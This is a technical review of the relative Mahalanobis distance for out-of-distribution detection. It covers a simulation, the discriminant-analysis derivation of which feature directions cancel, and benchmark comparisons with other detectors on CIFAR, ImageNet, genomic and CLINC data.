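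The first feature alone is enough to separate the novel points from the known ones. Novel points centred at +3 lie 2 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the nearest class mean. The Mahalanobis distance nevertheless had an AUROC of only 83.13%, and a short calculation shows why.

For a known input, each feature contributes the square of a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum over 1,024 features has a mean of 1,024 and a variance of 2,048. For a new input, the first feature contributes $(8+g)^2$ instead, where $g$ is a standard normal variable. This term has a mean of 65 and a variance of 258, so the total has a mean of 1,088 and a variance of 2,304.

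New inputs score 64 higher on average, but both groups vary a lot. When two sets of scores are normally distributed, the AUROC depends only on the gap between their means and on their variances, by a formula that Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) give in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. A sum of so many independent terms is close to normal, so the formula applies:

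$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{known}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{new}}^2+s_{\text{known}}^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{64}{\sqrt{2304+2048}}\right)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{64}{66}\right)\approx 83\%.$$

Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The gap of 64 is about as large as the noise of 66, and the noise comes almost entirely from the features that carry no information. The same novel inputs would give an AUROC of 99.4% with 100 features instead of 1,024, and 63% with 10,000.

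The background Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the class Gaussians in all the features except the first. There, its mean is 0, and its variance is the within-class variance of 0.0625 plus 1 for the distance of the class means from zero. Subtracting cancels the other 1,023 terms, apart from tiny estimation errors, and leaves

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)\approx\frac{(|z_1|-1)^2}{0.0625}-\frac{z_1^2}{1.0625}.$$

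For known inputs, both fractions have a mean of 1, so the score averages 0. For new inputs, the first fraction averages 65 and the second 8.5, so the score averages about 56. The subtraction reduces the gap between new and known inputs from 64 to about 56, but it removes most of the noise. In the table, "noise" is the square root of the summed variances, as in the formula.

| Score | Mean, known inputs | Mean, new inputs | Gap | Noise | AUROC |
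|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1,024 | 1,088 | 64 | 66 | 83% |
| Background distance alone | 1,024 | 1,032 | 8 | 64 | 55% |
| RMD | 0 | 56 | 56 | 15 | 100% |

Ren and colleagues also measured an AUROC of 100% for the RMD. The middle row resembles the CIFAR result, where the background distance alone scored 52.9%. That distance is nearly useless as a detector because it consists almost entirely of noise, but the same noise degrades the Mahalanobis distance.

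They repeated the test with features from small one-layer networks trained to tell the two classes apart. The Mahalanobis distances of known and new inputs again overlapped heavily, and the RMD again separated them perfectly.

The paper's appendix mistakenly describes the log-likelihood ratio in the first feature as nearly zero for new inputs, on the grounds that neither Gaussian fits them. The ratio averages about −27 for these inputs. Both Gaussians fit them badly, but the class Gaussian fits them far worse, because a new input lies 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean and only about 3 from the background mean. The appendix correctly describes the ratio as positive for known inputs, since the constant in the ratio brings their average to +1.4. The appendix's histogram is consistent with these averages, with RMD values around zero for known inputs and well above zero for new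 ones.

### Shared features are not always low-variance features

The simulation shows that features common to known and new inputs can hide a strong signal, and that subtracting the background removes their effect. It doesn't show how often this happens in real data. Ren and colleagues made the new inputs differ only in the one feature that separates the known classes. If the new inputs had differed by the same amount in any other feature, both distances would have risen by 64, so the RMD would have missed them.

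The simulation also doesn't support the other half of the diagnosis, that the useful axes are the ones with the most variance. All 1,024 features have the same within-class variance, so a partial distance, which keeps only the top axes by variance, would have no way to pick out the informative feature. The RMD detects it because the class means differ along that feature. The evidence that high-variance axes carry the near-OOD signal comes only from CIFAR.

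Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) later found, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, that this varies between networks. They tested a range of large pre-trained image models, with ImageNet as the familiar data, and recomputed the scores using only the highest-variance axes, then only the lowest-variance ones. Some models needed just a few high-variance axes to reach their best result, while others needed nearly all of them. One vision transformer, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, got its best result mainly from the low-variance axes. RMD substantially improved detection for this model too, which suggests that the correction can work even where the explanation based on the "top" axes does not hold.

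Janiak and colleagues also found that a large average difference along many axes does not guarantee good detection. They compared two versions of BEiTv2, one fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes and the other on ImageNet-21k. The first showed a larger average difference between familiar and novel images along many axes, but it was no better at detecting the novel ones. Comparing averages, as Ren and colleagues did to arrive at the 120 axes, does not account for how much the scores vary around those averages.

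## 2021: what the first experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) on four near-OOD tasks. In the first, a network trained on CIFAR-100 has to flag images from CIFAR-10. The second swaps the two datasets, so the network knows only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The third is the 2019 benchmark of bacterial genomes. The fourth uses CLINC, a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant. A classifier sorts the requests by what the user wants and has to flag those that fit none of the known intents.

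In these tests, Ren and colleagues compared the RMD only with the plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) and the maximum softmax probability (MSP), because both work on a trained classifier without modifying it. They left out methods that require retraining or tuning. Their results therefore show how much the subtraction improves on the MD, but not how the RMD compared with the best detectors of 2021.

### Networks trained from scratch

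For the image tasks they trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, the same type of network as in the axis-by-axis analysis. For the genomes they trained a convolutional network with 2,000 filters, each covering 20 letters of the sequence.

| Task (AUROC) | MSP | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vs new genera | 66.53% | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 80.14% | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.27% | 88.49% | 89.71% |

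The RMD beat MD on all three tasks, by 15.9, 6.1 and 1.2 points. But MD had done worse than MSP on all three, and the RMD beat MSP by only 2.5, 0.9 and 0.4 points. Ren and colleagues did not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the two smaller leads could be due to chance. The 2.5-point lead, on the genomes, looks more solid, because Fort and colleagues trained a similar network three times and found that the AUROC of MSP varied by about half a point.

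The gain was probably so small on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 because subtracting the background distance removed some signal along with the noise. Used alone, the background distance scored 83.8% on this task, so the novel images tended to lie further from the background Gaussian than the familiar ones did. It scored only 52.9% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so there was almost no signal to remove.

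Neither the normalising flow nor the partial distance, even with the best number of axes, reached MSP's 80.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) proposes a rule for picking the number of axes from the training data alone. The score keeps the axes with the most within-class variance, as many as are needed to account for 99% of the total. It stops at 95% instead if the variance falls off slowly, meaning that the last axis needed to reach 95% still has more than 1% of the variance of the first. Bolluyt and Comaniciu reason that a large pre-trained model leaves many of its features almost unused on a new dataset, and that dividing by those features' tiny variances magnifies noise.

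Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested the rule on three CLIP-type models without further training. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or microscope images of breast cancer, each paired with a group of near-OOD datasets and a group of far-OOD datasets. The partial distance beat both MD and the ordinary Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 averages. Their rule removes the main practical objection to the partial distance, but they did not compare it with RMD, and it remains unknown which correction works better.

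### Pre-trained models, before and after fine-tuning

By 2021, starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset was becoming standard. Ren and colleagues tried four kinds. ViT, a vision transformer, and BiT, a convolutional network, had learned to classify images from ImageNet-21k. CLIP had learned to match images with captions. BERT, a text transformer, had learned to fill in masked words, and for the genomes Ren and colleagues pre-trained a similar model on DNA.

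They first used the features of these models without changing the networks, though fitting the Gaussians still requires labelled training data. MSP is missing here because the networks have no output layer for the classes in question. They then fine-tuned every model except CLIP by training it further to classify the known classes, and scored the inputs again.

| Model and task (AUROC) | MD before | RMD before | MD after | RMD after | MSP after |
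|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BiT, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.04% |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% | – | – | – |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 83.57% | 91.19% | – | – | – |
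| BERT, known vs new genera | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| BERT, CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

Before fine-tuning, RMD beats MD in every row, by 3.2 to 16.5 points, with the largest gain on CLINC. We would expect large gains here given the diagnosis from the Wide ResNet, because a general-purpose model encodes a lot of information unrelated to the classes at hand, and known and new inputs share most of it.

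With the RMD, CLIP did slightly better than the Wide ResNets that Ren and colleagues had trained on CIFAR. Fort and colleagues had instead used CLIP to compare each image with the names of the known classes, which gave 69.5% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 89.2% in the other direction. The RMD did better on both, although the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP. When Fort and colleagues added the names of the new classes, both scores rose to 94.7%, but this requires knowing in advance what the novel inputs will be.

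The table gives BiT identical scores on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 before and after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning raised MD by at least seven points in every other row. This is probably a copying error, and the numbers seem to belong to the fine-tuned model, because Fort and colleagues had measured similar values for it (81.7% for MD and 81.2% for MSP). If so, BiT's performance on this task without fine-tuning is unknown. Ren and colleagues name BiT the best pre-trained model on this task, but the best may have been CLIP.

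After fine-tuning, the RMD lost most of its advantage. MD overtook it by 1.3 and 1.1 points on the two ViT tasks and by 0.3 points on CLINC. With ViT, the RMD also fell behind MSP on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The RMD still beat MD with BiT, by 3.2 and 0.4 points, and on the genomes, by a very large margin.

### Why fine-tuning helps the plain distance

Fort and colleagues had already examined how fine-tuning changes the features by plotting two known classes from CIFAR-100, sunflowers and turtles, together with automobiles from CIFAR-10. The pre-trained ViT separated the three groups well, but the automobiles got clearly higher Mahalanobis distances than the known classes only after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

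Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on labels makes most features discriminative, so the background Gaussian has little to cancel. They also suggest that pre-training followed by fine-tuning may produce features that already separate foreground from background. They tested neither idea, though an axis-by-axis plot for the fine-tuned ViT would have been an obvious check. The conjecture also doesn't explain why RMD did worse than MD in some cases instead of matching it. The background distance may have carried some signal in those cases, as it did for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

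Fine-tuning alone did not guarantee a good MD score, and the choice of model often mattered more than the choice between MD and RMD. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues measured an MD score of 95.5% with a fine-tuned ViT and 81.7% with the small BiT that Ren and colleagues also used. Classification accuracy explains only part of the difference, since a larger BiT classified slightly better than the ViT (91.6% versus 91.0%) but had a lower MD score, 90.1%.

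Labels in the pre-training data also made a difference. A ViT pre-trained without labels reached 88.8%, while one pre-trained with labels reached 93.1%. Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the second model early so that both classified about equally well. ImageNet-21k has labels for many kinds of animals and vehicles, so the features of a network pre-trained on it already cover much of what CIFAR-10 contains, even though those classes are new to the classifier.

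A correction also had little left to fix. When Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images with the smallest distances, the top ones were a fox mislabelled as a cat and a kangaroo mislabelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are classes in CIFAR-100, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Next came automobiles and trucks that the network classified as buses and streetcars. An AUROC of 96% still leaves many errors at a strict threshold. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, their best model had to reject 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images with MD and 37.7% with MSP.

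The 99.87% for ViT on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Fort and colleagues had obtained 98.42% with the same architecture and a slightly more accurate classifier. Their score means that 1.6% of image pairs were ranked in the wrong order, compared with 0.13% for the new result, and Ren and colleagues do not explain this twelvefold difference. The one-point lead of MD over RMD on this task is therefore weak evidence for MD.

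### How the scores change during training

The genomes were an exception, as MD reached only 55.9% on them even after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues tracked the scores through training and found that MD had done much better early on.

With the convolutional network, MD reached 66.2% at step 50,000, when the network classified 88.6% of the training sequences and 82.2% of the test sequences correctly. By step 500,000, the network had nearly memorised the training data, with an accuracy of 99.96%, and its test accuracy had risen to 85.7%, but MD had dropped to 53.1%. RMD rose with the accuracy and levelled off when the accuracy did. With BERT, MD also rose and then fell, peaking at 77.5% when the test accuracy was only 84.0%.

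| Network (AUROC on new genera) | MD, early in training | MD, at the end | RMD, at the end | MSP, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 66.19% | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| BERT | 77.49% | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

These curves probably explain a discrepancy between older results. In 2019, MD scored 52.5% on this benchmark, but Fort and colleagues later reported 64.8% with the same kind of convolutional network. They used the validation genera to pick the best checkpoint (a saved state of the network) for each score, so their MD result came from near its peak. Their 77.5% for BERT is the peak that Ren and colleagues describe. Fort and colleagues list it next to a classification accuracy of 89.8%, which is the accuracy at the end of fine-tuning, so apparently no single checkpoint achieved both.

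Someone without examples of new genera would not know when to stop training. Stopping at the right time would also lower accuracy by 3.5 points with the convolutional network and 5.9 points with BERT. Both the RMD and MSP avoid this trade-off. With BERT, MSP scored 73.5% at its best checkpoint and 72.0% at the end, while MD lost more than twenty points. The RMD's stability is therefore an advantage over MD, but not over all detectors.

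Ren and colleagues do not explain why MD's performance falls, but overfitting is one plausible cause. As a network memorises its training data, the training features of each class may contract around their mean, which makes the estimated within-class covariance too small for new data. Every test sequence then looks far from every class, whether or not its genus is known. The background covariance would also shrink in the directions where the class means do not differ, so most of the increase in distance would cancel in the RMD.

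Longer training can also hurt detection in text classifiers, even without overfitting. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports tests of several pre-trained text encoders at checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning. The encoders had converged by step 3,000, and the validation loss did not rise afterwards. Detection still got worse with training for almost every combination of score and encoder, especially when measured by the false positive rate, and the paper recommends stopping early. The only exception was the Mahalanobis distance on one encoder, so the collapse seen on the genomes does not always happen with this distance.

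### The genomics result in proportion

The abstract of the 2021 paper uses the genomics benchmark to show how much the RMD can improve on MD. The gains of about 16 points come from comparing the two at the end of training, when MD performs close to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, the RMD scored 72.04% and MSP 72.02%, so the background correction brought the distance level with the simplest baseline.

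The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues had reached an AUROC of 75.5% in 2019, but the comparison is fair only if the test data match. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of novel inputs, so it doesn't matter that the 2019 evaluation drew equal numbers of sequences from known and new genera, while TensorFlow, which distributes the benchmark, lists 100,000 test sequences from known genera and 600,000 from new ones. It is less clear which new genera the 2021 paper used. The benchmark has two sets of sixty, one for validation and one for testing, and the paper mentions only "60 OOD classes". The likelihood ratio had scored 77.5% on the validation genera, so its score is higher whichever set the 2021 paper used.

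Still, the RMD came within about three and a half points of the ratio without needing any generative model.

Another option is to change how the classifier learns. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) combines spectral normalisation, which limits how much the network can distort the distances between inputs, with a Gaussian process output layer, which makes predictions less certain far from the training data. On the genomics benchmark, each change alone improved detection compared with an ordinary network, averaged over ten training runs. Unlike the RMD, this approach requires retraining an existing classifier.

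## Which directions the subtraction keeps and which it discards

In the simulation by Ren and colleagues, subtracting the background distance removed the contribution of the 1,023 features in which the classes do not differ. More generally, for any trained classifier, the definitions of the two distances imply that an input can move by any amount along some directions in feature space without changing its relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). In the other directions, RMD keeps a fraction of the squared distance that depends on how well the direction separates the classes.

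The derivation assumes that both Gaussians come from the same training vectors, that the classes share one pooled covariance, and that both covariance matrices have an inverse. The features need not follow a Gaussian distribution. An inverse may not exist if some features hardly vary, so Linderman and colleagues first discard directions with almost no variance. Adding the same small constant to the diagonals of both matrices also works, since this only makes the within-class covariance slightly larger.

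### The covariances differ only through the class means

The deviation of a training vector from the overall mean has two parts, one from the vector to its class mean and one from the class mean to the overall mean:

$$z_i-\mu_0=(z_i-\mu_k)+(\mu_k-\mu_0).$$

Put this into the formula for the background covariance $\Sigma_0$ and multiply out. The mixed terms vanish because the deviations within each class add up to zero, which leaves

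$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,\qquad B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k(\mu_k-\mu_0)(\mu_k-\mu_0)^T.$$

The matrix $B$ is the between-class covariance, the spread of the class means around the overall mean. This equation is standard in discriminant analysis, a family of methods for finding directions that separate known groups. The tutorial *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) states it as "total scatter" equals within-class plus between-class scatter. In the earlier two-feature example, $B$ adds 4 to the variance of the first feature, raising it from 1 to 5.

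With $K$ classes, $B$ has rank at most $K-1$, so the class means spread out in at most $K-1$ independent directions. This is because the deviations $\mu_k-\mu_0$, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. For example, two class means always lie on a line, and three in a plane. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa, 2026) points out that this limit relies on each training input having exactly one label. If inputs can have several labels, the class means can spread out in as many directions as there are labels.

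### What cancels

The next step is to rescale the features so that every class has variance 1 in every direction:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu_0).$$

In these coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) to a class is the squared Euclidean distance to its mean. The background covariance becomes the identity matrix plus a rescaled between-class covariance, $\Sigma^{-1/2}B\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The second term has $D$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_j$ with eigenvalues $b_j$. Each $b_j$ is the variance of the class means along $u_j$ divided by the within-class variance. This ratio is called the Fisher criterion, and discriminant analysis finds the directions that maximize it.

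At most $K-1$ of the $b_j$ are positive. Let $r$ be their number, and number the directions so that these come first. They span the discriminant subspace. Write $t_j$ for the input's coordinate along $u_j$ and $m_{kj}$ for that of class mean $k$. In every direction outside the subspace, all class means have the coordinate zero, so the two distances are

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)=\sum_{j\le r}(t_j-m_{kj})^2+\sum_{j>r}t_j^2,\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z)=\sum_{j\le r}\frac{t_j^2}{1+b_j}+\sum_{j>r}t_j^2.$$

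The last sum is the same in both, so it cancels exactly:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z)=\sum_{j\le r}\left[(t_j-m_{kj})^2-\frac{t_j^2}{1+b_j}\right].$$

In the two-feature example, there is one discriminant direction and one that cancels. If $x$ and $y$ are the two features, the distances to the first class and to the background are

$$\mathrm{MD}_1=\frac{(x-0.8y)^2}{0.36}+y^2,\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0=\frac{(x-2-0.8y)^2}{4.36}+y^2.$$

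Subtracting removes the $y^2$ term, so the RMD depends only on $x-0.8y$. This combination is zero at a new point C, (8, 10). C's Mahalanobis distance is 100, far above the threshold of 5.99, but its RMD is −0.9. That is the same as at the centre of the first class, and lower than the −0.6 of point A, a typical member of that class. Moving C ten times as far out, to (80, 100), raises its Mahalanobis distance to 10,000 but leaves its RMD at −0.9.

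A shift cancels when it leaves $x-0.8y$ unchanged. Within each class, the two features rise and fall together, and C goes undetected because both of its features increase in the proportion that this correlation predicts. The point (0, 10) is shifted only in the second feature. The class means are equal in that feature, but the point still has an RMD of 155 because a large second value without a matching first value changes $x-0.8y$.

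The softmax classifier that matches these Gaussians ignores the same directions as the RMD, because it depends only on differences between the class distances, and the sum over $j>r$ cancels in those differences. The class probabilities of this idealised classifier determine all the coordinates $t_1,\dots,t_r$, so one could compute the RMD from them alone. A real softmax layer has separately trained weights, so the match is only approximate. The approximate match may still help explain why the RMD and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) were so close in many of the first experiments.

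### How much weight the remaining directions keep

Inside the discriminant subspace, the subtraction removes part of the distance. Multiplying out the term for one direction, and leaving out the indices, gives

$$(t-m)^2-\frac{t^2}{1+b}=\frac{b}{1+b}\,t^2-2mt+m^2.$$

For an input far from all the classes, the first term is much larger than the others, so the RMD keeps a fraction $b/(1+b)$ of the squared distance. This is also the fraction of the total variance along the direction that comes from differences between the classes. It is 94% if the between-class variance is 16 times the within-class variance, as for the informative feature in the simulation, 50% if the two variances are equal, and 9% if $b$ is 0.1.

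The closest published version of this formula comes from speaker recognition, where researchers already commonly scored a recording by the ratio of its likelihoods under a speaker's model and a "universal background model". Wang (2020), in *Remarks on Optimal Scores for Speaker Recognition*, analysed this ratio for Gaussians and obtained the same weight on the squared features, the between-class variance divided by the sum of the between-class and within-class variances. Wang also showed that invertible transformations of the features, such as rescaling, leave the score unchanged. In Wang's model, the speakers' means vary in every direction, so the subtraction doesn't completely cancel any direction.

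The weight depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so a direction with very little variance can keep almost its full weight if the class means differ along it by more than the small spread within each class. This could explain why the RMD improved detection for one vision transformer even though Janiak and colleagues found most of the signal in low-variance directions.

The other two terms also have an effect. Completing the square in the formula above gives

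$$\frac{b}{1+b}\left(t-m-\frac{m}{b}\right)^2-\frac{m^2}{b},$$

so the lowest score is not at the class mean but further out, at $m+m/b$. For the informative feature in the simulation, this is 4.25 within-class standard deviations from the overall mean instead of 4, which hardly matters. For two equally common classes with $b=0.1$, the class means lie at ±0.32 and the lowest scores at ±3.5. An input has to move out to 6.6 standard deviations before its score is as high as at the class mean again. The effect in one such direction is small, lowering the score by less than 1, but a network with many classes may have hundreds of weakly separating directions.

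Wang noticed related behaviour in speaker recognition. If the variance within classes is much larger than the variance between them, the ratio acts less like a distance and more like cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Completing the square also shows that the RMD to each class is a single weighted squared distance, apart from a constant for that class. Janiak and colleagues analyse it as two separate distances because the two covariances may come from different estimates. If both Gaussians are fitted to the same training data, the two distances combine into one that gives zero weight to every direction outside the discriminant subspace. If the background Gaussian is fitted to other data, such as a general text corpus, $\Sigma_0$ no longer equals $\Sigma+B$, and no direction is guaranteed to cancel exactly.

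### How many directions are left

The number of directions the RMD can use is at most the number of classes minus one or the number of features, whichever is smaller.

| Network and training data | Classes | Features | Directions kept, at most | Directions cancelled, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | 9 | 503 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 640 | 99 | 541 |
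| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 768 | 9 | 759 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,048 | 999 | 1,049 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,000 | 768 | 768 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the RMD reduces a vector of several hundred numbers to nine before computing a distance. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 768 features, the class means can differ in every direction, so the subtraction doesn't have to cancel any direction completely. It can still nearly remove a direction whose $b$ is small.

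The limit of 99 discriminant directions for CIFAR-100 is not far from 120, the number of axes along which Ren and colleagues saw a difference between familiar and novel images. The similarity could be a coincidence, because their axes were those with the most within-class variance, not the discriminant directions. Measuring how much of each axis lies in the discriminant subspace would be an easy way to check.

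The limit also holds after fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the differences between its class means span only nine independent directions, even if every one of a vision transformer's 768 features differs between classes. The other 759 directions cancel however long the network trains. This counts against the conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features discriminative and so leaves the background Gaussian little to cancel.

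Fine-tuning can change the weights of the nine discriminant directions. Janiak and colleagues found that it tends to increase the spread between classes while preserving the spread within them. This raises $b$ and brings the weights closer to 1, so the RMD becomes more like MD within the discriminant subspace. If the novel inputs also differ in the remaining directions, only MD can use that difference. This would explain why the RMD fell slightly behind MD with the fine-tuned vision transformer instead of matching it.

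### A far input that the RMD misses

We can illustrate the drawback of the cancellation by changing only the novel inputs in the simulated data. They now match the two known classes in the first feature but are shifted by 10 standard deviations in the second, which has nothing to do with the classes.

The Mahalanobis distances of known inputs do not change. For the novel inputs, the same calculation as before, with a shift of 10 instead of 8, gives a mean of 1,124 and a variance of 2,448, so the AUROC is

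$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{100}{\sqrt{2448+2048}}\right)\approx\Phi(1.49)\approx 93\%.$$

The RMD doesn't contain the second feature, so novel and known inputs have the same distribution of scores and the AUROC is 50%. When the Gaussians are fitted to a finite sample, the discriminant direction tilts very slightly towards the second feature, but this makes almost no difference. The table gives results of the same calculation for other shifts.

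| Shift of the novel inputs | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 standard deviations in the first feature | 83% | 100% |
| 10 standard deviations in the second feature | 93% | 50% |
| 20 standard deviations in the second feature | 100% | 50% |
| 8 in the first and 10 in the second | 99% | 100% |

A larger shift in the second feature does not help the RMD detect an input. If the input also moves in the first feature, the RMD can detect it equally easily however far it has moved in the second. Whether the subtraction helps or harms detection therefore depends on the direction in which the input differs from the training data. The cancellation does not prevent the RMD from detecting a far-OOD input if enough of the input's displacement lies along the class directions.

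If the displacement instead points in a random direction in the rescaled feature space, the share of its squared length that falls inside the discriminant subspace is, on average, the number of discriminant directions divided by the number of features. This is 9/512, or 1.8%, for the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, and 99/640, or 15%, for the CIFAR-100 network. The displacements of real images are not random, though, because a network learns features that respond to particular shapes and textures, and an unfamiliar image may activate some of the features that the network uses to tell the known classes apart.

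### Detectors that use the discarded directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi had already detected images of house numbers using directions of little use for classification. Two later detectors deliberately use such directions, and their results show how much signal the RMD may discard.

*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) rescales the features by the within-class covariance and splits them into two parts with discriminant analysis, much as in the derivation above. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean in the discriminative part, and the distance to the mean of all the training data in the remaining part, where the classes overlap. Its score adds the two distances, with a weight on the second.

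For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they assigned 1,000 directions to the discriminative part. At most 999 directions can separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the RMD would completely cancel every direction in the remaining part. They compared the detectors on six sets of novel images.

| Score on ResNet-50 | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.6% | 53.2% |
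| Remaining part alone | 86.6% | 53.7% |
| Both parts, weighted | 87.2% | 49.9% |

The part that the RMD discards was almost as good on its own as the whole Mahalanobis distance. Chen and colleagues gave it five times the weight of the discriminative part in their combined score. They did not test the RMD, so it is unclear how much worse it would have performed using only the other 999 directions.

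Which part worked better depended on the novel images. The discriminative part had the lower FPR95 on SUN and Places, two collections of scenes, and on iNaturalist images of plants and animals. The remaining part did better on close-up textures and on ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, two collections of varied objects.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a classifier's logits do not change when the features move perpendicular to the weight vectors of all the classes. It describes earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily while confining the change in the features to such directions. The images no longer resembled anything in the training data, but the classifier remained highly confident. If the classifier's weights match those of the Gaussians, $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$, the RMD does not change along these directions either, so it would miss the altered images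 too.

With a network trained on ImageNet, a score that measures only the angle between a feature vector and the space spanned by the class weights reached an AUROC of 95.5% on textures. This was better than every score that Wang and colleagues computed from logits or probabilities. The residual, a related score that measures how far the features extend outside the directions in which the training data vary most, did better still. Both scores were less effective on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between its species, which require information about individual classes.

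They therefore combined the residual with the logits $l_i$. Their detector treats the rescaled length of the residual as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and uses that class's softmax probability as the novelty score. This gives the same ranking as

$$\alpha\,\lVert\text{residual}\rVert-\log\sum_i e^{l_i},$$

where $\alpha$ makes the extra logit as large, on average, as the largest ordinary logit. With one large network, the average AUROC over four sets of novel images was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method. The residual is not quite the part that the RMD discards, because Wang and colleagues choose its directions by their total variance, without first rescaling by the within-class covariance. Chen and colleagues compared the two choices and found that their own remaining part detected novelty better, by 2.6 points of AUROC on ResNet-50 and 1.3 on a vision transformer.

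These results make it likely that the RMD discards useful signal on some networks, but that doesn't necessarily make it worse than MD. The discarded directions also contain noise, and many novel inputs may move far enough along the class directions to be detected without them. In benchmarks by Linderman and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the RMD had a slightly higher average AUROC than MD on far-OOD images, even though it could use only nine directions.

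## Large image benchmarks, 2022 to 2024

Subtracting the background distance discards directions in which far-OOD images may stand out, so the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) might improve near-OOD detection but worsen far-OOD detection. The first experiments could not show this because all four tasks were near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues tested both near-OOD and far-OOD images in OpenOOD v1.5, which compares nearly 40 detection methods under the same conditions.

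### The OpenOOD v1.5 tests

The benchmark has four parts, each with a different in-distribution dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes), and ImageNet-200 (200 of those classes). For each CIFAR dataset, the near-OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

Both ImageNet parts use the same novel images. One near-OOD set is SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The other is NINCO, whose 5,879 images Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked by hand in *In or Out?* (2023). The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O.

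Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of the smaller datasets and used a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They tuned methods with adjustable settings on a separate set of novel images, whose categories do not appear in the test. RMD and the plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) have no settings to tune, so only other methods benefited from this step.

The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC, then the average far-OOD AUROC. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network and simplifies the rest.

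| Familiar data (near / far AUROC, %) | MSP | MD | RMD | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 84.20 / 89.72 | 89.80 / 92.20 | 75.27 / 78.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 78.20 / 80.58 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 82.38 / 93.90 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 55.44 / 74.25 | 76.99 / 86.38 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

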